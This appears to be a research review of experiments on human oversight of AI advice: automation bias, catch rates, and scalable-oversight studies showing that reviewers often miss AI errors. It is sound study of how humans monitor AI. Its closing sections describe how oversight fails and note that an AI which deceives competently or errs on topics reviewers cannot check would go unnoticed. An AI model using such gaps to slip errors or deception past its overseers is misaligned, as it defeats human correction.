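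Students differed considerably in how much they relied on the aid. Those who felt it relieved them of responsibility for the gauges and the map made more omission and commission errors, as did those who believed it made them more accurate. The correlations ranged from 0.44 to 0.66. Students who thought the aid erred more often tended to make fewer errors. However, they answered these questions after the session, so some may have been describing what they had just done rather than the beliefs that led them to do it.

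### Whether a second crew member helps

Airliners carry two pilots partly so that one can catch the other's mistakes. In another experiment, Skitka compared 48 students who worked alone with 48 pairs on the same kind of flight simulation. In each pair, both students were responsible for monitoring. The "pilot" handled the controls, and the "co-pilot" also had to solve multiplication problems, which stood in for a real co-pilot's other duties.

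The aid failed to announce six events and gave a wrong instruction at six others. On average, participants missed 1.85 of the unannounced events and followed 3.25 of the wrong instructions. Pairs did no better than people working alone, as Skitka, Mosier and Burdick also reported in the published version of the study.

If two people each miss 31% of events and their mistakes are independent, both will miss the same event about 10% of the time. The pairs would then have missed about 0.6 of the six events, but they missed nearly two, so their mistakes were evidently far from independent. Both students were watching the same display with the same aid, and each could leave the monitoring to the other. Skitka cites earlier research in which people in groups of three made more than twice as many errors at spotting brief flashes on a screen as they did alone.

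The experiment is weak evidence about real cockpits, though. The co-pilots were students busy with arithmetic, and they had none of airline crews' practice in cross-checking each other. A parallel simulation with professional pilots found the same errors in two-person crews, so a second pilot does not eliminate these errors. But no pilots flew alone for comparison, so it is unclear how much a second pilot helps.

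Skitka also varied what participants learned beforehand:

| Training | Wrong instructions followed, out of six |
|---|---|
| Told that they could verify the aid's instructions | 3.84 |
| Told that they must verify them | 3.31 |
| Told to verify them and taught about omission and commission errors | 2.59 |

Only the last group did significantly better than the first, and it still followed 43% of the wrong instructions. Adding the word "Verify" to the aid's messages made no difference, and none of the training reduced omission errors. One plausible reason is that people have to watch constantly to catch an event the aid has failed to announce, whereas a wrong instruction gives them something to check at a particular moment.

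The 2010 review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concluded that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias, and that it affects experts as well as novices. The students' results are consistent with the conclusion about training if "prevent" means "eliminate", but teaching people about specific errors did reduce one of those errors by about a third.

### When the machine also decides and acts

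Automation can advance by taking over more of the job as well as by becoming more reliable. One system might highlight an unusual reading, another might diagnose the fault, and a third might choose a remedy and carry it out. Researchers call how much of the job a machine does the degree of automation. It can rise while reliability stays the same, although designers tend to hand more of the work to machines that have proved reliable.

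*Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues, 2014) combined 18 experiments that compared different degrees of automation. With more automation, people and machines together performed better in routine operation, and people's workload tended to fall. But performance was worse when the automation failed, and people had a poorer grasp of the situation.

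The harm was most likely when automation went from helping people analyse information to choosing actions for them. Someone who only approves or watches the machine's choices can lose track of a situation they would have to follow if they were choosing themselves. They may then notice a failure but recover from it badly. Catch rates would not show this problem because they measure whether people object to an error, not how well they deal with it afterwards.

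More automation can still be worthwhile if failures are rare enough. Suppose it saves $10 an hour in routine operation but makes each failure $5,000 more costly. It pays off as long as failures are more than 500 hours apart. Operators who seldom see a failure will have trouble judging whether failures are that far apart.

The trade-off may also be weaker outside the laboratory. Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, looked for it among licensed operators in a nuclear power plant simulator and did not find it. Operators who know a plant well and have a rich set of displays may keep track of events even when a machine does more of the work. Students with only minutes of practice on an unfamiliar display lack that advantage, so experiments with them may exaggerate the danger. But expertise doesn't fully explain the difference,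 since the pilots who missed failures in Mosier and Skitka's simulator were also experienced.

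## Experiments that vary how accurate the AI is

An AI's judgement of a job applicant or a heart sound can be wrong without looking wrong, so the person reviewing it needs skill as well as attention. In several experiments, researchers gave participants advice of known accuracy on tasks like these and recorded how often participants went against it.

### Recruiters with a better or a worse AI

Dell'Acqua recruited 181 professional recruiters to test his model's prediction that a better AI can lead to worse joint decisions. He hired them online at their usual rates, which averaged $40.25 an hour, and paid a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy. Each recruiter judged 44 applicants for a software job on mathematical ability alone and decided whom to interview. The applicants' details came from an international survey that included a mathematics test, so he knew which decisions were right. Recruiters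 clicked buttons to open parts of each résumé, and the website recorded their clicks and how long they spent.

Each recruiter randomly received an AI that was always right, one that was right 85% of the time, one that was right 75% of the time, or no AI. The instructions stated how accurate the AI was. Recruiters first judged four applicants alone and eight with the AI, and learned after each decision whether they had been right. The analysis covers only the last 32 decisions, which came without feedback, and leaves out 19 recruiters who failed an attention check.

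| | No AI | 75% accurate AI | 85% accurate AI | Perfect AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions that followed the AI | – | 53% | 74% | 85% |
| Seconds per applicant | 20.2 | 30.2 | 18.8 | 18.8 |
| Clicks per applicant | 8.1 | 8.7 | 8.2 | 8.1 |
| Correct decisions | 72.3% | 75.4% | 74.4% | 84.8% |
| Accuracy on a 10-point scale | 7.08 | 7.37 | 7.16 | 7.84 |

(The figures for time, clicks and accuracy add the estimated effect of each AI to the average for recruiters without one.)

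The clearest difference was in time. Recruiters with the 85% accurate AI spent 11 seconds less on each applicant than those with the 75% accurate AI, but about as long as recruiters with no AI. So the weaker AI may have made people more careful, rather than the better one making them careless. The number of clicks to open information did not differ significantly between the groups.

The evidence on accuracy is weaker. The share of correct decisions differs by one percentage point between recruiters using the two imperfect AIs, which could easily be chance (p = 0.5). The 10-point scale combines each decision with the recruiter's confidence, so an extremely confident decision scores 10 if right and 1 if wrong. On that scale, recruiters with the weaker AI score higher, but the difference is of borderline statistical significance (p = 0.05 or 0.06, depending on the statistical controls). Dell'Acqua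 had registered both measures in advance.

The effect appears to come mainly from experienced recruiters. Among the 72% who reported considerable recruiting experience, the weaker AI raised the share of correct decisions by 3.1 points and the better one by 1.0. Among the others, the gains were 0.4 and 2.5 points. These estimates have standard errors of 1.7 points or more, so the pattern is only suggestive. Experienced recruiters also gained less from the perfect AI, which fits with their relying on their own judgement. According to the paper's abstract, recruiters with the weaker AI learned to work with it better over time, but their advantage over recruiters without AI was 3.3 points in the first half of the task and 3.1 in the second.

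Dell’Acqua does not report catch rates, but his figures allow a rough calculation. Because each decision is a yes or a no, a recruiter can be right only by following a correct recommendation or rejecting a wrong one. If e is the AI's error rate, the catch rate h is

h = 1/2 + (share of correct decisions − share that followed the AI) / 2e

Over 1,000 applicants, this gives the following counts:

| | 75% accurate AI | 85% accurate AI |
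|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations | 250 | 150 |
| Wrong recommendations caught | 237 | 78 |
| Correct recommendations | 750 | 850 |
| Correct recommendations rejected | 233 | 184 |
| Mistakes in the final decisions | 246 | 256 |

The catch rate is 95% with the weaker AI and 52% with the better one. The 95% figure depends on the weaker AI's exact error rate, and would be 87% if that AI erred on 30% of these applicants instead of 25%. The drop is large either way, as the fading-scrutiny hypothesis predicts.

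Yet most of the final mistakes with the better AI came from rejecting good advice. Recruiters missed 72 of its errors and overruled it 184 times when it was right. Accepting all its recommendations would have led to 150 mistakes instead of 256. Unaided recruiters were right 72% of the time, less often than even the weaker AI. Recruiters with the perfect AI knew that it was right more than 99% of the time, but they still overruled it in 15% of cases and were wrong every time. These results support the persistent-resistance hypothesis, which Dell'Acqua's model leaves out.

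Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, a blog post on the experiment, concludes from the same figures that employers should take recruiters out of simple prediction tasks like this one. He also points out that, besides giving different percentages, the instructions said the better AI had performed "very well" and made "a few" mistakes, while the weaker one had performed "well" and made "some". Recruiters may have responded more to this wording than to the percentages. He doubts that the difference in accuracy would replicate, but is more optimistic that the differences in time and effort would.

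The study's reputation is stronger than its results. The HBS AI Institute presents it as foundational research. Recruiters with high-quality AI made slightly better decisions than those with none, but a passage that Collins quotes from Ethan Mollick's book *Co-Intelligence* says they made worse ones.

### Fact-checkers and an AI that states its confidence

Agarwal and colleagues studied how people respond when a single AI's confidence varies from answer to answer. In July 2024 they asked 1,501 American adults to judge whether 30 statements based on Wikipedia were true. For each statement, participants saw GPT-4o's estimate of the probability that it was true. The researchers had adjusted these estimates so that, for example, about 80% of the statements rated 80% likely to be true were true. GPT-4o, then a leading model, had no internet access, but participants could search the web. They earned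 35 cents for each correct answer and saw the right answer after each statement.

People spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI rated it certain to be true than when the AI rated it 50% likely to be true. This roughly matches the checking rule.

Although participants spent less effort, they still didn't follow the AI enough. When it rated a statement below 33% or above 69%, they would have been right more often by accepting its answer. They did better than the AI only on statements rated between those limits. At 50%, where following the AI is no better than tossing a coin, they were right 62% of the time.

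To find out why, the researchers estimated how participants combined the AI's assessment with their own evidence. A simplified version of the rule is

odds of truth = (AI's odds)^b × (odds from the person's own evidence)^c

If true and false statements are equally common and the two sources of evidence are independent, the correct weights are b = 1 for the AI's rating and c = 1 for the other evidence. Agarwal and colleagues estimated that participants used b = 0.8 and c = 1.6. Suppose the AI rates a statement 80% likely to be true, which is odds of 4 to 1, and a web search gives evidence of 2 to 1 against it. The correct conclusion is odds of 2 to 1 in favour, or 67%. Someone using the participants' weights would arrive at 50%.

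Participants lost accuracy mostly because they were overconfident in their own evidence. Correcting that would have raised accuracy by 1.7 percentage points, while correcting the low weight they gave the AI would have added only 0.1. They were also overconfident in their final answers. Of the statements they rated as certainly false, 29% were true. Radiologists in an earlier study had the opposite problem, with estimated weights of 0.26 on the AI and 0.87 on their own evidence. The researchers suggest that professionals may know their own abilities but distrust outside advice.

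In September 2024, about 2,000 new participants judged some statements with the AI's assessment and others without it. Without it, they spent 48 seconds on each statement instead of 45, but were right 68.9% of the time instead of 72.3%. The information in the assessment raised accuracy far more than the lost effort lowered it. The researchers also estimated how often participants' own evidence would have led to the right answer. Showing the assessment reduced this by only 0.1 percentage points overall, but by 2.7 points on statements that the AI rated less than 25% likely to be true.

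### Leaving only the uncertain cases to people

Because participants beat the AI only when it was unsure, Agarwal and colleagues tried letting the AI decide the other cases by itself. The time in this table is an average over all statements, including those that nobody reviewed.

| Who decides | What people see | Correct | Human time per statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, in every case | No AI assessment | 68.9% | 48 seconds |
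| People, in every case | The AI's assessment | 72.3% | 45 seconds |
| People, in every case | One of three broad ratings | 72.5% | 45 seconds |
| AI if confident, otherwise people | The AI's assessment | 74.9% | 20 seconds |
| AI if confident, otherwise people | Only the average for uncertain cases | 74.7% | 16 seconds |
| AI, in every case | – | 73.3% | None |

Dividing the cases between people and the AI gave better results than having people review every one, and took less than half the time. It also beat the AI alone by 1.6 points, so the people contributed something. A statistical formula that optimally combined the AI's assessment with each participant's answer reached 75.3%, hardly more than the simple division.

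The drawback is that nobody catches the AI's errors in the cases it decides. When it rates a statement 70% likely to be true, it decides the case itself and is wrong about 30% of the time. For fact-checking this is still an improvement, because people would have made even more mistakes on those statements. But the calculation treats all mistakes as equally bad. If approving a false statement did ten times as much harm as rejecting a true one, people should review many more of the statements the AI would approve. The division also depends on the AI's confidence being accurate, because nobody would review its most confident errors.

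Showing people the AI's view of an uncertain case added only 0.2 points, which could be due to chance. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), human raters were significantly more accurate than an AI fact-checker on the cases where it was less confident, and the researchers worried that showing raters its answers might hurt their accuracy. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) partly supports this concern. On 122 questions where the AI was unsure, and an independent opinion would have been most useful, people adopted its suggestion 77% of the time when it was right and 61% of the time when it was wrong, so they challenged only 39% of its errors.

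Because GPT-4o is now an old model, Agarwal and colleagues estimated what would happen with GPT-5.6 Sol, a frontier model in mid-2026, which could search the web. They ran no new trials with people. They assumed that people would respond to a 90% rating as participants did in 2024, whichever model produced it.

| Estimated results | GPT-4o | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 73.3% | 86.4% |
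| People decide every case with the AI's assessment | 74.1% | 83.0% |
| Best division of cases | 75.7% | 86.7% |
| Share of cases left to people | 45.5% | 13.9% |

Having people review every case gives slightly better results than GPT-4o alone, but results 3.4 points worse than GPT-5.6 Sol alone. The best division of cases between people and the AI still gives people about one case in seven, but they are only slightly better than the AI on those cases, so the total gain almost disappears.

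People's real contribution could be even smaller. A model that searches the web may find the same evidence they would, whereas GPT-4o had to rely on memory. The 86.4% figure also understates the newer model's accuracy. The researchers examined 20 of its apparent errors and found that the database's answer was wrong or ambiguous in 12 of them. But people who knew they had a much better AI might learn to override it less.

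### Physicians and an AI that gets worse

The recruiters and fact-checkers knew how reliable their AI was. But a deployed system can become less accurate without warning, for example after a software fault or a change in the patients it is used on. *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 30 physicians and 18 final-year medical students would notice.

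Each participant classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal, with advice from an AI that had supposedly been 96% accurate in testing. The researchers actually controlled its recommendations, which were right for 90% of the first ten recordings, 60% of the next ten, 50% of the third ten and none of the last ten. For the last ten, the sound wave shown on screen also came from a different recording, as an extra clue that something was wrong.

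Participants' accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. All of the AI's recommendations in the last block were wrong, so participants caught 58% of its errors. They did worse than the AI alone when it was good, and better once it was useless, but in the last three blocks they did worse than people working unaided. Afterwards, only six of the 48 participants mentioned unprompted that the AI had become less reliable. When asked directly whether anything had changed, 18 said they had noticed a decline.

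Some of this is understandable. A physician who is right 80% of the time alone would disagree with about two in ten recommendations from an AI that really is 96% accurate, mostly because of the physician's own mistakes. In the second block they would disagree with about four, but four or more disagreements would also happen about one time in six with the 96% accurate AI, so they could not conclude much. In the last block they would disagree with about eight, which would happen less than one time in 5,000 if the AI were still 96% accurate, so by then they had ample reason to suspect it.

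Half of the participants had to give their own answer before seeing the AI's, and could then revise it. This is a form of cognitive forcing, which makes reviewers think or commit to an answer before they accept the AI's. Answering first did not help. In the last block, that group's final answers were right for 52% of the recordings, compared with 65% for the group that saw the AI's answer at the start. With 24 people in each group and ten recordings in the block, this is weak evidence that answering first does harm, but it does not support the idea that doing so protects against a failing AI.

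The answer-first group's initial answers, given before they saw the advice, were about equally accurate in all four blocks, so fatigue or harder recordings probably don't explain the decline. People had the skill to do better but gave up some of their correct answers. Their confidence in their initial answers still fell as the AI deteriorated. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that repeated disagreement with a supposedly excellent AI made people doubt themselves instead of the AI. Trust in the AI fell only from 3.4 to 3.0 on a five-point scale.

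### Lie detection and diagrams

In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments*, Loconte, Monaro and colleagues (2025) gave 373 people the verdicts of a fictitious AI lie detector that was either 54% or 89% accurate. This gap in accuracy was much wider than the one between the recruiters' two imperfect AIs. Each person read ten statements about events such as car accidents, saw the AI's verdict on a scale from lie to truth, and marked their own verdict on the same scale.

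People stayed closer to the accurate detector's verdicts than to the poor detector's, but their adjustments still made the accurate detector's verdicts less accurate. The researchers measured performance by the chance that a random true statement is rated more truthful than a random lie, where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. The accurate detector scored 0.90 alone and 0.76 after people adjusted its verdicts. The poor detector scored 0.54 alone and 0.57 with people, an insignificant change.

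Participants also moved further from the detector's verdicts when it was more confident. This is partly an effect of the scale, because someone who ignores the AI and marks the middle will be further from an extreme verdict than a mild one. The scale doesn't explain why people resisted accusations much more than verdicts of honesty. On average, they moved the accurate detector's accusations 17 points towards truth, but its verdicts of honesty only 3 points towards a lie. The researchers suggest that people presume honesty and dislike accusing someone of lying. A false challenge may therefore reflect reluctance to act on the AI's advice as well as doubt about whether it is right.

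In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026), 577 participants watched an AI tool draw ten diagrams, of which one, three or five were wrong. The study measured reliance by how much they then bid for the chance to use the tool themselves and win $0.50 if it drew the right diagram. The average bid was $0.27 after one error, $0.24 after three and $0.21 after five.

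Participants who expected the tool to keep succeeding at the rate they had seen, and who cared only about average winnings, would have bid $0.45, $0.35 and $0.25. By that standard, the most accurate tool was the most undervalued. But participants had to write their own prompts, and some may have bid less because they doubted their ability to do it. Whether the tool had failed on easy or hard diagrams made no significant difference, although the researchers had expected mistakes on easy ones to put people off more. Bids measure willingness to use an AI, so this experiment doesn't show whether people would have caught its errors.

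### Why the results differ

The headline results seem to conflict, because recruiters appear to trust a good AI too much and fact-checkers too little. Sorting the results by the AI's own accuracy removes much of the conflict:

| Task | AI alone | People with the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Heart sounds, last block | 0% | 58% |
| Fact-checking with GPT-4o | 73% | 72% |
| Recruiting with the weaker AI | 75% | 75% |
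| Recruiting with the better AI | 85% | 74% |
| Heart sounds, first block | 90% | 81% |
| Recruiting with the perfect AI | 100% | 85% |

People defer more to an AI when it is more accurate, but not by enough. In these tasks, human review improved the results when the AI was less than about 75% accurate and made them worse above that. This threshold is close to the accuracy the recruiters and fact-checkers could achieve alone, so more skilled reviewers would presumably still be useful with a more accurate AI. The same people can also trust an AI too much in some cases and too little in others. The recruiters with the better AI missed half of its errors and rejected a fifth of its correct recommendations.

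People sometimes override an AI that is more accurate than they are because they are overconfident, and pride may be another reason. *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (2025) found that concern about their image made people follow an AI 4.5 percentage points less often, even though they knew it was 85% accurate. The answers they gave instead were right only about 25% of the time, so their performance fell by 2.7 points.

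Compared with having no AI, the better AI cut recruiters' time by about 7%, and seeing the AI's assessments cut fact-checkers' time by about 8%. Recruiters with the better AI also spent nearly 40% less time than those with the weaker one, but that is a difference between two AIs, so it can't be compared with the 8% for fact-checkers.

The information people received may matter too. A recruiter who hears that an AI performs very well doesn't know which recommendations to doubt, so a recruiter who makes less effort may do so on right and wrong recommendations alike. The fact-checkers saw a new probability for every statement and could focus on the doubtful ones. They also learned the right answer each time, whereas the physicians reviewed all 40 recordings without learning whether they or the AI had been right.

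On the effect of AI accuracy, the fact-checking experiment deserves more weight than the recruiter study because it had far more participants and the researchers confirmed most of their predictions in a second trial. But neither provides much evidence about how people oversee an AI that errs in 1% of cases. Every AI whose overall accuracy the researchers set in these experiments was wrong at least 10% of the time, except the perfect AI, which had no errors to catch.

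## Experiments with reviewers who believe the AI knows more than they do

A more accurate AI usually also has a better reputation, and the recruiters in Dell'Acqua's experiment received both a higher accuracy figure and a more flattering description. To separate the effects of accuracy and reputation, researchers can show everyone the same output, with the same errors, and change only what they say about its source. Any difference in how people respond must then come from their beliefs about the source.

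### Identical grades from an AI or a colleague

Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI’s errors?*, ran an experiment of this kind with 1,339 Greek schoolteachers. Each teacher saw one piece of student work in their own subject, with a checklist that marked each of the work's five parts as correct or incorrect. The work came with a grade of 5 out of 10, which was always wrong. The work deserved an 8 in the harsh scenario, where four parts were correct, and a 2 in the lenient scenario, where only one was. Some teachers read that a colleague had given the grade, and others that an AI system had. All the teachers then gave their own grade.

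The researchers measured the gap between each teacher's grade and the deserved one. A teacher who left the 5 unchanged had a gap of 3, and one who fully corrected it had a gap of 0.

| Suggested grade | Average gap, colleague's grade | Average gap, AI's grade | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too harsh (5 instead of 8) | 1.38 | 1.58 | +0.30 (0.10 to 0.50) |
| Too lenient (5 instead of 2) | 1.93 | 1.81 | −0.11 (−0.63 to 0.41) |

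Teachers corrected a harsh grade less fully when they thought it came from an AI rather than a colleague. The main measure was the gap between the teachers' grades and the deserved ones. After adjustment for teachers' characteristics, subjects and regions, the gap was 0.30 larger for grades attributed to an AI, which is the often-quoted 22% increase. Without the adjustment, it was 0.20 larger, or about 14%. Monash Business School's *AI blind spot* reports that the AI label made teachers much less likely to correct a harsh grade, but these figures don't measure how many teachers made a correction.

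The label also made a fairly small difference. Teachers who thought a colleague had given the harsh grade removed about 54% of the three-point error on average, compared with 47% for those who thought an AI had given it. Both groups left roughly half of the error in place, although they had a checklist showing what the work deserved. Every group saw a suggested grade, so the experiment can't show how much of the remaining error the suggestion caused. Some teachers may not grade by counting correct parts, which could also explain some of it.

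For lenient grades, the label made no significant difference. That estimate is too imprecise to rule out an effect as large as the one for harsh grades, but a combined analysis found a significant difference between the two scenarios.

It is unclear why teachers deferred to a harsh AI. *Teachers say they distrust AI but still accept its harsh grading mistakes* (Dolan, 2026) reports that teachers rated the AI as less competent than a colleague, but also that they accepted its harsh grades because they thought it competent. The underlying paper contains the same tension. Its statistical analysis attributes 73% of the effect to the AI's perceived ability, yet teachers rated the AI's ability below the human's in both scenarios, which makes perceived ability a poor explanation for why they deferred to the AI more. Teachers also gave these ratings after grading, so some may have been justifying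 what they had just done.

The effect was clearest among teachers who were under 51, had a postgraduate degree or were confident with technology, though Goulas and colleagues caution that the estimates for some of these groups overlap with those for other teachers. The stakes were also low. The survey took about seven minutes, no real student received the grade, and the researchers gave €0.50 to charity for each completed response.

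People who are reading a text, rather than checking it for errors, may not respond to a label saying an AI wrote it. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, tested this with 1,601 Americans. The messages argued for public policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes, and shifted readers' views by almost 10 percentage points on average. According to Hedrih (2026), in *Slapping an “AI-generated” label on political messages doesn’t stop people from believing*, labeling the author as an AI or a human expert made no difference to how persuasive the messages were, although most readers believed the label.

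### Losing faith after seeing a mistake

People may lose confidence in a well-regarded algorithm after seeing it make mistakes. In *Algorithm aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) asked people to bet on forecasts by either a statistical model or a person, for example about how well business students would do. People who had watched the model make forecasts, including some bad ones, were less likely to bet on it than people who had not, even if they had seen it do better than the human forecaster. Researchers now use "algorithm aversion" more broadly to mean preferring human judgement to an algorithm despite evidence that the algorithm is more reliable.

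Professionals can undervalue an AI's advice too. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, found that radiologists gave too little weight to the AI's assessment and treated it as independent of their own. The AI's predictions did not improve their performance on average. If a radiologist and an AI both suspect a tumour because of the same shadow on an X-ray, their agreement is weaker evidence than two separate findings would be.

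Algorithm aversion should protect people better from a bad AI than from a good one, because a good one makes fewer mistakes that could put them off. It also depends on people finding out about the mistakes, either by recognising a wrong answer or by hearing about its consequences. The forecasters in the 2015 experiments learned what had happened, but the physicians who classified heart sounds did not, and the physicians' trust in the AI barely fell even when all its answers were wrong.

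### Deference and knowledge of AI

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) recounts how failures in the automated tracking and identification systems of Patriot missiles contributed to two accidents that killed three people in 2003. The crew of the American warship USS Vincennes made the opposite mistake in 1988. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports that the ship's combat system correctly identified an Iranian airliner as civilian, but that the crew rejected the identification and shot the plane down.

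To find out who is prone to each mistake, Horowitz and Kahn gave 9,000 adults in nine countries a simplified version of the task. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether a partly hidden aircraft belonged to their own country or an enemy. In most rounds, they then received advice from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers chose at random whether the advice was right. They also varied whether they described the adviser as extensively tested and trained or as still undergoing testing and training.

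People with the least knowledge and experience of AI had a 20% chance of changing their answer after AI advice. The chance was 25% for people with a moderate background and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it. On this account, complete beginners are wary of AI, people with some experience trust it too much, and the most knowledgeable are better at judging when to rely on it.

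The curve is weaker evidence for that account than it looks. The lower rate among experts could mean that they rejected more bad advice, more good advice, or both. The upper end of the curve is also based on relatively few people, since three quarters of participants scored below about 0.31 on an index that runs from 0 to 1. And unaided, participants did little better than chance, correctly identifying an average of 2.65 of five practice aircraft when guessing would give 2.5.

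Describing the AI as extensively tested made people only about 1.7 percentage points more likely to change their answer. The effect was largest among people who already trusted AI in general.

### Military cadets

Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2025 with 236 cadets at the US Army academy at West Point, and compared them with 702 university-educated members of the original sample aged 25 or under. Cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of the easier rounds analysed, including rounds where the advice was right, and the comparison group did so in 9.0%. When the researchers looked only at rounds with wrong advice and adjusted for practice scores, age and attitudes to AI, cadets had an 8.3% chance of following the advice and the comparison group had an 18.2% chance.

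Military training might explain this, but so might growing familiarity with AI, since the researchers surveyed the two groups three years apart and most people became far more familiar with it in that time. The kind of person who goes to West Point might also differ from the other group regardless of training.

Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of rounds. This figure probably exaggerates their resistance, because it may include rounds in which the AI agreed with the participant. The analysis covers 516 rounds for the cadets and 1,592 for the public, close to the total number of easier rounds with AI advice. If it includes all of those rounds, a participant who gave the right answer and kept it when the AI agreed was counted as rejecting correct advice.

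The cadets responded more to the adviser's reputation than the young public did. They changed their answers in 8.5% of rounds when the adviser was "extensively" tested and in 4.6% when it was still in testing. For the young public, the rates were 11.7% and 11.4%. Kahn and colleagues take the cadets' response as a sign of well-calibrated trust, but the better-tested adviser was no more accurate, because the researchers had made the advice right or wrong at random. Trusting well-tested systems more helps an officer when those systems are more accurate, but it would also lead them to defer to a bad system with an impressive testing record.

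### Answering what you know and deferring on the rest

Reviewers of advanced AI may have no way to check its answers, unlike a teacher who can grade with a checklist or someone who can see an aircraft clearly and compare it with a guide. Researchers in scalable oversight look for ways to supervise an AI that knows more than its overseers. To tell whether the oversight worked, they need tasks that overseers can't do well alone but whose answers somebody knows.

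Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, tried a design called sandwiching, which Ajeya Cotra had proposed. It uses a model that is better at a task than ordinary people but worse than experts. Ordinary people try to get reliable answers from the model without help from experts, and the experimenters then compare these answers with the experts' answers or an answer key.

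Participants chatted with an AI assistant while answering specialised exam questions or questions about a 5,000-word story they had only five minutes to read. With the AI's help, they scored about 10 percentage points higher than the AI alone and up to 36 points higher than they had unaided. Bowman and colleagues found this encouraging. However, each task had only five participants, and the results leave out the best one, who had outscored the AI without help and so did not fit the design.

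Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, reanalysed the conversations and suggested a less encouraging explanation for the exam results. Participants may have answered the questions they knew and accepted the AI's answers to the rest. That would produce higher scores than either the person or the AI would get alone, without anyone examining the AI's reasoning.

Suppose a reviewer knows the answers to 400 of 1,000 four-option questions. Guessing on the rest would bring the reviewer's total to about 550 correct answers. A weak AI gets 650 right and is equally accurate on the questions the reviewer knows and on the rest. A stronger AI gets 900 right, including all 400 that the reviewer knows.

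| | Weaker AI | Stronger AI |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers, AI alone | 650 | 900 |
| AI errors the reviewer catches | 140 | 0 |
| AI errors the reviewer misses | 210 | 100 |
| Correct answers, reviewer and AI together | 790 | 900 |
| Catch rate | 40% | 0% |

With the weaker AI, the pair does much better than either alone, which looks like successful oversight. With the stronger AI, the reviewer follows exactly the same strategy and catches nothing. If k is the share of questions the reviewer knows and a is the AI's accuracy on those questions, the reviewer adds

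k × (1 − a)

to the AI's accuracy. This shrinks to zero as the AI learns everything the reviewer knows. The final answers still improve, because the stronger AI makes fewer errors, but if it began to give false answers on subjects the reviewer knows nothing about, the reviewer would accept all of them.

The evidence that Bowman's participants used this strategy is indirect. On the exam questions, participants sent an average of 4.5 messages before a correct answer and 5.6 before a wrong one, and they did best when they sent none. Recchia and colleagues found the same pattern in a replication with a stronger model. The pattern is consistent with participants already knowing many of the answers they got right. But people probably also ask more about harder questions, so the pattern doesn't show that questioning the AI was useless. On the story questions, where participants could not have known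 the answers in advance, the number of messages made no significant difference. Participants still beat the AI on those questions, so the strategy can't explain all of the original result.

### Questioning the AI directly

Recchia and colleagues then ran a pilot with questions that few participants could answer from their own knowledge. The questions covered contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. Each of 192 people answered four two-option questions, discussed them with GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, and then gave final answers. Participants knew that the model was usually but not always right. Its initial answer, which the researchers had obtained in advance, was right for three of each person's four questions.

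Participants were right 55% of the time before talking with the AI and 71% afterwards, but they would have been right 75% of the time if they had accepted its initial answers.

Half of the participants first read two arguments by the AI, one for each option. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), the extended version of the paper, reports that these participants were right 73% of the time, compared with 69% for the others. The difference was not significant overall, but the arguments did improve accuracy when the AI's initial answer was wrong. The researchers had not planned that comparison, so it needs confirmation. Offering participants a £6 bonus for ways of questioning an AI that would make it more accurate had no significant effect.

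Participants ended up with the right answer in 72 of the 192 cases (37.5%) in which the AI's initial answer was wrong. In 20 of those 72, the AI had switched to the right answer during the conversation, so participants only needed to accept what it said. In 40 others, participants did scrutinize the AI, either getting it to contradict itself or piecing together the right answer from its replies, but these cases make up only about a fifth of its initial errors. Recchia and colleagues warn that looking for contradictions won't work against an AI that is consistently wrong or that deceives people competently.

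### Research that made people surer of wrong answers

People might do better with more time, more money and outside sources to check. For their main experiment, Recchia and colleagues hired 106 British freelancers, who each answered 48 similar questions over several weeks. For each question, they read an answer and reasoning from GPT-4, a stronger model than the one in the pilot, then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online without AI chatbots. GPT-4's answers were right 75% of the time. Half the participants also received AI-written research questions to help them check GPT-4's answers.

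| | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 alone | 75% |
| People who saw its answer and did research | 74% |
| People who also received research questions | 73% |
| Ten people who did research without any AI | 73% |

After all that research, participants did no better than if they had accepted the AI's answer unread. The research questions did not help either, and they slightly reduced accuracy in the first of two waves of participants. Experts examined the questions for the 12 problems GPT-4 had got wrong and thought only 39% of those questions were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer.

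Participants became more confident in GPT-4's answers after their research, even when those answers were wrong. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour evidence that supports what one already believes. Many participants said they found nothing that contradicted the AI and took this as a sign that it was right. One wrote about a legal question, "I had no choice but to lean towards the answer AI provided".

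A reviewer who looks for errors and finds none can reasonably become more confident in the AI's answer. Suppose a reviewer is 75% sure that the AI is right, and research would expose 40% of its errors. A reviewer who finds nothing wrong should then be about 83% sure, even if the AI is wrong. But in the 40% of wrong answers where research exposes the error, confidence should fall to about zero. Averaged over all the wrong answers, confidence should therefore fall from 75% to 50%, but in the experiment it rose.

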